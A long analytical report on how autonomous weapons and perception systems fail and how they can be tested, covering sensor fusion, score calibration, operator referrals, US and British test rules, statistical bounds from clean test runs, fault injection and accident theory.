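Combining frames can also make an error hard to correct. After ten frames, "launcher" leads "truck" by 40 points to 10. Suppose the drone then circles round and captures five frames that favour "truck" just as strongly. "Launcher" still leads by 45 to 30, and the scores are level only after ten such frames. Designers can reduce the problem by gradually reducing the weight of older frames, or by giving little weight to a frame taken from nearly the same angle as the last one.

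A label that flickers between two classes also causes trouble. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, mention hysteresis as a cure, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A drone might mark an object as a target when its confidence rises above 90% and unmark it only when confidence falls below 50%. This stops the flicker, but a wrong mark then stays longer.

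The planner receives the harvester labelled as a launcher, with 99.98% confidence. It adds the harvester to the target list, may reroute the drone to keep it in view, and shows the operator a score that looks like near-certainty. If the network had labelled the harvester a truck, a drone searching for launchers would have flown on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, states as a general rule that a perception error reaches the plan only if it changes something the planner uses.

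### Measuring the effect on the vehicle

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the standard scores for detection and tracking treat all errors equally. To find out which errors matter, testers feed false perceptions to the driving software and watch what the vehicle does.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with injected errors. Roughly one in a hundred of the crossings without errors ended in a collision.

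| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no error |
|---|---|
| Another car goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.9 times |
| Directions are wrong | 2.5 times |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |

Duration and frequency mattered too. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds by 2.3 and permanent ones by 3.9. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% made no clear difference, while a probability of 50% multiplied the odds by 8.5. So the driving software could tolerate rare errors, which is somewhat reassuring for a network that fails at random but not for one that fails on every frame showing a harvester.

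The effect of an error could also depend on its direction. Shifting everything 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but shifting it to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. The tests used only one junction and a simple driving rule, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. A sideways shift in position did not clearly increase collisions, but it brought the cars 1.5 metres closer together on average, so a test oracle that counts only collisions would have passed it. Unlike the ranking, this result should carry over to other tests.

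*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the emergency braking software treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment. The software braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the motorway runs ended in a collision. Phantom objects caused emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, though most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

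Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames cut the false braking by 63.7%, but it also delays the response. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car on a motorway covers about six metres and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 60. A second safeguard slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. Collisions with a vanishing car fell to 9.4%, and journeys took 6.8% longer. Ganiuly and colleagues name neither their simulator nor their detection network, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

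### Calibrating the score

A score is calibrated if labels with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. One simple way to calibrate scores is to divide the raw scores by a number *T*, chosen so that the resulting percentages match the accuracy on labelled test pictures. With *T* = 2, the harvester's raw scores become 2, 0.5 and 0.25, and the share for "launcher" falls from 92.6% to 71.6%.

The label is still "launcher", so calibration helps only if a later stage acts on the lower score. Calibration also depends on the test pictures used to choose *T*. Rainey's networks were right 79% of the time on average at the lower radar angles and 54% at the steeper one. A *T* that suited the lower angles would leave the scores at the steeper one far too high, and an army entering a new theatre has no labelled pictures for choosing a better value. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that networks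 can make overconfident predictions on this kind of unfamiliar input.

Even if an image recognition network really is 90% accurate, that may not be enough. Nagy and Miller remark that 90% accuracy is fine for recommending shoes, but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another remedy is a separate detector that asks whether the picture resembles the training data at all. Rainey and colleagues tested one that works like this:

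1. Just before its final step, the network has reduced each picture to 256 numbers, which act as coordinates. The detector stores these for a large set of training-style pictures.
2. It measures the distance from each stored picture to its nearest neighbour, and sets a limit that 1% of them exceed.
3. It flags a new picture if its nearest stored neighbour is further away than that limit.

The detector flagged every one of 7,200 photographs of small objects and every one of 7,200 images of random noise. Real radar images of the right vehicles were much harder. The team's counts for four of the networks, at the lower radar angles, give these miss and false alarm rates:

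| Network | Labels that were wrong | Wrong labels the detector missed | Right labels it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 53% | 23% |
| B | 20% | 53% | 26% |
| C | 19% | 77% | 14% |
| D | 13% | 44% | 29% |

The detector flags images that look unfamiliar, but the networks labelled many unfamiliar images correctly and many familiar ones incorrectly. As a result, the detector missed about half or more of the wrong labels with three of the four networks. At the steeper angle, it flagged 109 of the 114 images for network D, which had labelled 87 of those 109 correctly.

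Researchers often score such detectors on how well they separate two very different collections of pictures, and this one scored perfectly. A buyer should instead ask what share of the network's wrong labels the detector catches on images from the weapon's sensor in the region where it will operate.

### Comparing different sensors

A harvester that resembles a launcher in a camera image may look quite different on radar. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of real launchers and mistake 5% of harmless vehicles for launchers, and their errors are independent.

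| Rule | Launchers missed | Harmless vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 5% |
| Report if either sensor says "launcher" | 1% | 9.75% |
| Report only if both do | 19% | 0.25% |

A vehicle avoiding obstacles should use the second rule, and a weapon selecting targets should normally use the third. The choice is harder for missile defence, because a missed detection can lead to as many deaths as a false report.

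These calculations fail if both sensors go wrong for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. The frozen struts on the F-35 are an example, and an inflatable decoy with a heater and metal foil is designed to cause such a failure. Combining sensors also introduces a new fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that vibration can shift two sensors relative to each other, so that they place the same object in two positions.

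### Abstaining in favour of a person

A network can also abstain, passing doubtful cases to an operator. If Network D, the most accurate of the four, handed over every flagged image, it would refer 32% of all images, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 12.8% to 8.3%.

At that rate, a drone that labels 200 vehicles an hour would refer 64 of them to the operator. About 50 of those labels would be right and 14 wrong, and another 11 wrong labels would pass without a referral. If each referral takes 30 seconds, two drones would fill the operator's whole hour. An operator who finds that nearly four in five referrals were unnecessary will probably start approving them unread. Larwood and colleagues describe how people can either ignore a system they no longer find useful or accept its output without understanding it.

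Nobody appears to have published figures on the harm done in combat when a network abstains too often. The 6.8% longer journeys in the braking simulations reflect peacetime conditions, and slowing down does more harm under fire. A drone that waits for an answer may miss its chance to hit a launcher that is about to move, and a gun that waits may let a missile through. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, no answer will come, so the designer still has to choose what the weapon does without one. An enemy who learns what makes a network abstain can also trigger abstentions deliberately, perhaps with netting or smoke.

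The rules still create an incentive to add a person. Nagy and Miller explain that the US Navy's safety reviewers require a close check of the code for critical functions, which is impractical for a trained network. If a person takes part in the function, its criticality rating falls and the check is no longer required. This is reasonable if the operator has time and a separate view of the target. If the operator sees only "launcher, 99.98%", the function is just as dangerous despite its lower rating.

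### Cummings's argument from self-driving cars

Armies rarely publish their systems' mistakes. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, therefore looks to self-driving cars, which rely on similar networks and whose operators must report crashes to the US government. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorts the crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

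| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car braked hard and another hit it from behind | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

According to Cummings, developers had expected only the two smallest groups. The other two appeared once the cars were on public roads, and the industry still knows of no way to prevent false detections. She expects weapons to have the same weaknesses and to leave people less time to step in. She wants physical test ranges and shared test procedures, and warns that armies that test only in simulation may never discover such failures. She doesn't want a ban, because the same technology has so many civilian uses.

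Her clearest example is a crash in San Francisco in 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its accelerometers had registered a collision just after a camera detected her, but the software no longer represented her as being there. The harvester's tracker held on to its evidence for too long, but in this case a tracker that kept its objects longer might have stopped the car.

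The figures are less certain than they appear, because the "possible" false detections are inferred from rear-end collisions, which also make up around 30% of crashes between human drivers. Of every hundred crashes, 50 were rear-end collisions and 50 were not. At the human rate, those 50 other crashes would come with about 21 rear-end collisions, which leaves 29 to explain. In some of those 29, the car may have braked correctly but more sharply than the driver behind expected. Part of her separate case against generative AI in weapons is also out of date, since it relies on tests of GPT-4 and on the claim that such models can't reliably do mathematics.

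The best reply to Cummings is that half of a fleet's crashes can have one cause even if the fleet crashes far less often than human drivers do. She rejects claims that the cars drive better than people, since remote staff help them. But her objection affects who deserves the credit, not how many people get hurt, and an army would also have staff supporting its weapons. A weapon should be compared with soldiers doing the same job, and the crews in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases made fatal or nearly fatal identification mistakes themselves. Unlike a car in traffic, which has to do something, a weapon can also hold fire when its sensors disagree.

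This reply refutes any claim that a network is unfit for weapons merely because it makes mistakes, but it is weaker against her point about unexpected failures. An army can show that a network misidentifies fewer targets than soldiers do only if it can count the network's mistakes. A road crash leaves a damaged car and a report, but a drone that mistakes a harvester for a launcher and destroys it may record a destroyed launcher, and nobody may go to check. People on the road also mostly want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy will search for whatever the network gets wrong.

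Her own evidence suggests that test ranges may not be enough either. The two largest groups of crashes appeared only after the cars had driven in ordinary traffic, whereas the staff of a test range choose what a weapon encounters. Range testing would probably reveal that a network mislabels harvesters only if the staff had included one in the test.

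## Official test requirements and how much testing can prove

US rules require autonomous weapons to handle failures safely and to pass realistic tests. The rules let each programme decide which faults to test and how many test runs are enough.

### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the 2023 version appears to be the latest it has published. The directive's closest equivalent to a required safe state is its rule for a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

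That rule works only if the weapon can tell that it has broken its limits. A drone that receives false satellite signals may be ten kilometres outside its area while its computer places it inside, so nothing triggers the rule. Two other requirements help a little. The operator's display must give "transparent feedback on system status", and before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use. The directive does not specify what share of failures either requirement should detect.

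The directive requires "rigorous" and realistic testing against an adversary who takes countermeasures. Any software change after the initial operational tests requires new tests to confirm that the safety features still work. Testers must identify new operating states, and a change to the rules for moving between states may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. These requirements are suited to finding mode errors like Watchkeeper's, but the directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles.

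Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks and their targets are equipment, such as incoming missiles. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles appears to be exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. Congress has since passed a law requiring notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

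Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Testers must combine live equipment with simulation to "explore failure states" and to study performance "under degraded states safely". They must assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, which must include unfamiliar examples and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". Live fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets, must include attempts to deceive its AI or poison its data.

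Once the system is in service, test organisations must support its monitoring, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and the ability to return to "safer modes". Fuzz testing feeds a program random or unexpected inputs, much as ASTAA did. The manual gives it only as an example of current science, so a programme could comply without it. Neither document requires fault injection by name. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The directive still covers a weapon that uses them, but in much more general terms.

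Two Department of Defense guidebooks are for developmental testers, who look for faults while engineers are still building the system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that "traditional comprehensive testing approaches are no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output unpredictably. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) has sections on failure path testing, boundary testing and runtime assurance. It comes closest to the methods in the preceding sections, but it is advice, and its introduction says "this guidebook is not a directive".

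| Subject | Required | Only suggested or given as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | End the engagement or ask the operator | Return to an earlier software version or a "safer mode" |
| Degraded operation | Explore failure states with live equipment and simulation | Failure path testing |
| Runtime monitoring | A monitoring regime before fielding, for weapons under senior review | Automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, runtime assurance |
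| Bad input | Allowance for erroneous inputs in the independent test data, and attacks on the AI in live fire tests | Fuzz testing |

No row gives a number. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains none itself.

### Britain's safety cases

The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 is based on a safety case rather than a list of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The engineers who write it have to list the hazards and explain why each is acceptable. A reviewer can then look for missing hazards, which is harder to do with only a set of passed tests.

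The method depends on how honestly people apply it. In September 2006 a Nimrod, an RAF surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and had left many of the hazards unresolved. In response, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, which later issued the safety advice on Watchkeeper between its two crashes.

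### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December no revised text appeared to be public, so nobody outside the government can tell what has changed or whether the Pentagon has finished the revision.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that definition and the Pentagon enforces it, testers will have to put weapons into conditions their designers didn't intend, which in practice means injecting faults. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard test methods for national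 security AI, but White House officials will review these first, and some may remain classified. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year.

CSIS wants the revision to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets and assigns drones to them. An American battlefield program like Ukraine's Delta would then fall under the same test rules if it began choosing targets by itself. The argument for including such programs is strong because an error in one could misdirect hundreds of weapons at once.

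Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has released little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders have no baseline for judging a change.

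A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, or at least a very loose use of the phrase, because the 2023 text covers weapons that need no operator after activation. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could meet by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

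In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter framework in its draft of the 2027 defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the framework's requirements, which include a means of ending an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft still needed the approval of both houses.

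A repository that includes near misses would be useful because accidents are too rare to measure well. If an army records one accident in a year, the true average could be from almost zero to 5.6 a year, at 95% confidence. If it also records 30 near misses, their true average is between about 20 and 43 a year, which is precise enough to show whether a new software version has doubled the rate. However, the repository would still omit silent failures that nobody discovers.

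The same draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these weapons are robust. In May 2025 Hegseth had ordered that office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025. Automated tests can help a smaller staff do more testing, but someone still has to judge the results, and on these figures each person will have far more weapons to judge.

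### The case for fielding faster

People who want to move faster argue that waiting also harms people. A base that needs a new anti-drone gun remains exposed to drones while the gun is tested. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors deployed autonomous systems with little human oversight. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

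CSIS makes the most developed argument for early use. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", it warns, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States can't match that learning by deliberating. On this view, early use is a form of testing, and better than testing on a range because the enemy is real. CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting in their own exercises now, with systematic evaluation after each mission, and to expand autonomy gradually.

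*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo dated 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027, only ten months later, as the date for the new command to begin operating.

The argument about learning is good, and the Patriot's history supports part of it, since the corrected software reached Dhahran a day too late. But CSIS also observes that no country has yet fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone, with Russia the closest, which weakens its case for urgency. An army also learns from a failure in combat only if it recognises the failure. Ukraine's drone crews see many of their mistakes on video, but the Patriot crew at Dhahran had no recorder and saw nothing on its screen.

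### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon fails on each mission with an unknown probability *p*, and that the missions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of no failures in *n* missions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. A weapon that failed more often would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 300.

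| Clean runs | Failure rate that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, and the true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of test runs. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The formula gives the same answer, since 3/275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. In 2003, Patriot needed a rate below one wrong shot in about 450,000 sorties. To show that it met that rate, testers would have to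 see 1.35 million sorties without a wrong shot, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war.

Software updates make this harder because, strictly, the count starts again with each new version. A programme that flies 20 test missions every working day and updates its software every two weeks gets 200 runs of each version, for a bound of 1.5%. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, and they will often be right, but the claim then rests on that argument rather than on the count.

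The assumption that test runs are independent is also easy to violate. Suppose a team flies 300 missions over ten routes, 30 times each, and the terrain on a route entirely determines whether the drone succeeds. The team has in effect run ten tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 26%. Varying the weather, lighting, traffic and faults between runs brings the total closer to 300 independent tests.

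The bound assumes that test missions are drawn at random from the same mix of conditions as in service, which is the harder assumption to meet for a weapon. An enemy who discovers that the weapon fails in one kind of smoke will use that smoke, and a failure that occurred in one mission in 10,000 on the range may then occur in every mission. The deliberate manipulation Gallego warns about can therefore invalidate the bound.

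Running new software in "shadow mode" is one way to satisfy those who want speed. The software receives live data aboard a ship or vehicle already in service and makes decisions, but isn't connected to a weapon. At 1,000 tracks a day, it would make 300,000 decisions in 300 days, under real conditions and at little risk. But the decisions aren't fully independent, since the same airliner may cross the radar every morning, and someone has to find out which tracks the software labeled correctly.

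### Failures that nobody notices

The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers notice every failure. Let *c* be their detection coverage, the share of failures that they notice. A run then produces a visible failure with probability *cp*, so a clean record shows only that *cp* is below 3/*n*, and

*p* ≤ 3/(*cn*).

On one robot that ASTAA tested, 64% of the bugs broke the specification without causing a crash or hang, so testers who looked only for crashes and hangs would have had a *c* of about 0.36. This is a share of bugs, not failed missions, but it is one of the few published figures. With 300 clean runs, the bound becomes 3/(0.36 × 300) = 2.8%. The testers would need 833 clean runs to bring it back to 1%.

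| Detection coverage *c* | Bound after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 75% | 1.3% | 400 |
| 36% | 2.8% | 833 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |

If *c* is zero for some kind of failure, test runs provide no evidence about it, however many there are. Doubling *c* has the same effect as doubling the number of runs, and adding a few invariant checks to raise *c* may cost far less than several hundred more flights.

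### Estimating coverage by fault injection

A tester can't measure *c* from a clean record, because the failures that nobody noticed aren't in it. Fault injection gets round this by creating failures that the tester knows about:

1. Inject one fault in each run of a simulator.
2. Use the simulator's own record of what really happened to decide which runs failed.
3. Give the ordinary test oracle only the information it will have on the range, and count how many of those failures it notices.
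4. Divide the failures noticed by all the failures.

Suppose 100 injected faults cause 60 failures, and the oracle detects 45 of them. The estimate of *c* is 45/60, or 75%. The other 40 runs don't count, because a fault that the system tolerates produces no failure to detect. With only 60 failures, *c* could be as low as 64% at 95% confidence. A cautious tester would use 64%, which makes the bound 3/(0.64 × 300) = 1.6%. The two calculations each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

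The estimate depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. An invented example shows how much:

| Kind of failure | Share that the oracle notices | Share of failures in the test | Share of failures in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by impossible values | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Caused by missing messages | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Caused by plausible but wrong values | 10% | 10% | 50% |

For the test mix, *c* is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86%. The same oracle has a *c* of only 51% for the mix in service, which raises the bound after 300 clean runs from 1.2% to 2.0%. Impossible values are the easiest faults to generate and notice, so a tester who injects mostly those will overestimate *c*. Watchkeeper's half-metre heights and the RTK convoy's slow drift belong in the last row.

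Testers can make the mix of faults more realistic by basing it on accident reports, maintenance logs and recorded interference. A national repository of near misses would also be a good source. Testers should also report *c* separately for each kind of fault, so that a commander who expects jamming can apply different weights.

Engineers can roughly check an automatic oracle without injecting faults. Suppose they review the video of every ordinary test flight and find 20 failures, 15 of which the oracle had flagged. The oracle's coverage of real failures is then about 75%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The coverage estimate will be too high if the engineers and the oracle tend to miss the same subtle failures, which is likely.

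Fault injection can also shorten the search for rare failures. The probability of an unsafe mission caused by one kind of fault is

P(fault) × P(unsafe outcome, given the fault).

Suppose a drone's satellite receiver fails on one mission in 1,000. A tester injects that failure into 300 varied runs, and every run ends safely. The probability that a receiver failure makes a mission unsafe is then at most 1%, so this fault makes at most one mission in 100,000 unsafe. Without injecting failures, the tester would have needed about 300,000 missions to support the same claim. However, if an enemy jams the receiver on every mission, the probability of receiver failure is 1, and the bound on unsafe missions rises to 1%.

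### Testing for long enough

If nothing fails in *T* hours, the same reasoning gives a bound of 3/*T* failures an hour. Three hundred two-hour missions and six 100-hour runs both total 600 hours, so both give a bound of 0.005 failures an hour. But only the long runs could have exposed a fault like the Patriot's clock error, which took about 20 hours to stop the battery from tracking its targets. The formula is valid only if the hundredth hour is no riskier than the first, which isn't true when a clock drifts, a program slowly uses up its memory, or a counter approaches its maximum value.

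In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power after 248 days of continuous power. A counter in each generator's control unit would overflow, and the unit would enter its failsafe mode. If the crew had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would all shut down at once. The 248 days is consistent with a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths of a second, or 248.6 days. Each unit would have entered its own safe state, as each of the 30 drone boats did when they all stopped at once, but the combined shutdown would have put the aircraft in danger.

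A tester can reproduce the 248-day overflow in minutes by starting the counter just below its limit. This works for counters the tester knows about, and a soak test can catch problems with some of the others. In a soak test, the team runs the system without a restart for longer than any unit will run in service, and compares its clock, free memory and calculated position with outside references every hour. These comparisons are essential because a Patriot battery left running for 100 hours with no target would have appeared to be working normally.

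A test should run at least as long as users keep the weapon running in the field. The Patriot would have passed a test that lasted only the few hours its designers expected it to run. Testers should ask units in the field how long they actually leave the equipment on, and ask again whenever the weapon is sent somewhere new.

### The argument that accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. He began with the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a relief valve stuck open in March 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators cut back the emergency supply because another instrument suggested that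 the reactor had too much water.

Perrow blamed two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of small failures, and tight coupling lets them spread. Nuclear power stations have both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others.

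Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections. The standby rule for Patriot launchers, which contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, is an example if Hawley's account is right. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both.

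"Normal" here doesn't mean frequent. Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, and might still be decades apart.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the original Directive 3000.09, applied the theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). An autonomous weapon is tightly coupled because it can act faster than a person can intervene. Enemies also try to create conditions its designers never considered, and every copy of the software has the same flaws. Scharre accepts that testing makes failures less likely but denies that it can eliminate them, so he also asks how much damage a weapon could do before someone regains control. If a faulty gun attacks one wrong target a minute and its crew needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, it will attack ten wrong targets. If a person has to approve each shot and questions the first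 strange result, the failure may end there.

The theory implies that testing every component separately proves little, and that the interesting failures come from combinations. If 50 components can each be in ten states, there are 1,225 pairs of components and 122,500 pairs of states. Each run puts every component in one state and so covers 1,225 pairs of states, so a few hundred well-chosen runs can cover them all. Combinatorial testing, which Manual 5000.101 names as an example of current science, selects runs this way. Combinations of three components have 19.6 million possible sets of states, and the order in which things happen multiplies the total again.

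So a team that takes Perrow seriously would also test how well the system limits damage. It would inject a fault known to cause a wrong engagement and measure how many shots follow, how far the error spreads to other units, and how long the crew takes to stop it. Limits on ammunition, area and time loosen the coupling by giving people a chance to step in, so they are worth having even if nobody can predict the fault.

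### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that should have had many accidents by Perrow's reasoning but didn't. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described American aircraft carriers, where young crews who constantly change jobs land jets on a short moving deck beside fuel and bombs. The crews trained continually and checked each other's work, and even a junior sailor could call off a landing. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. This suggests that an organisation can combine strict procedures with improvisation.

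Some of the strongest numbers come from the US Navy's submarines, 16 of which were lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. The last was the USS Thresher, with 129 people aboard. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires written proof of the quality of every part that keeps water out and gives separate inspectors the power to stop a boat from sailing. In the more than 60 years since, the Navy has lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20. That difference is too large to be luck, though better designs must explain some of it.

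Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of American nuclear weapons for near misses. He had expected the military's strong safety record to support the Berkeley researchers, but found so many close calls that he sided largely with Perrow. He also found that units had reasons to hide their mistakes, which prevented others from learning from them. A clean record can therefore mean either that an organisation is safe or that it doesn't report its mistakes.

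Both theories are hard to refute. Believers in high reliability can blame any accident on an organisation that fell short, and followers of Perrow can say after any long safe period that the accident just hasn't happened yet. Few of the accidents in earlier sections fit Perrow's strict definition, because somebody usually knew about the fault beforehand. The Project Office knew about the Patriot's clock problem, other sailors knew about the Gettysburg's IFF problems, and Lockheed Martin knew about the F-35's sensor problems. An organisation that passes on bad news could probably have prevented those failures. The shooting down of the F/A-18 near Karbala comes closer to Perrow's definition, because it combined a false missile track, a misleading mode and an ambiguous order.

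Autonomous weapons are unlikely to match the submarine record. Scharre points out in *Army of None* (2018) that the safest military organisations rely on experienced people who work closely with their equipment every day and can step in when it behaves oddly. A fully autonomous weapon acts without those people. Wars are also too rare for organisations to learn from them routinely, and the enemy changes the task each time. The high-reliability approach can still help a lot before and after the mission, in maintenance, software updates, training and the investigation of near misses. SUBSAFE's use of separate inspectors is an argument against shrinking the Pentagon's independent test office.

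If safety depends on the organisation, testers have to test the organisation too. They could insert a false track during an unannounced exercise, with the launchers locked, and watch whether anyone questions it, whether the doubt reaches the person who gives the order, and whether the next watch hears about it. A crew that catches 30 false tracks in 40 such drills has a detection coverage of 75%, measured the same way as for software. The crews shouldn't know when a drill is coming, but somebody outside the exercise must always be able to tell a drill from an attack. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. According to Sagan, they had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.
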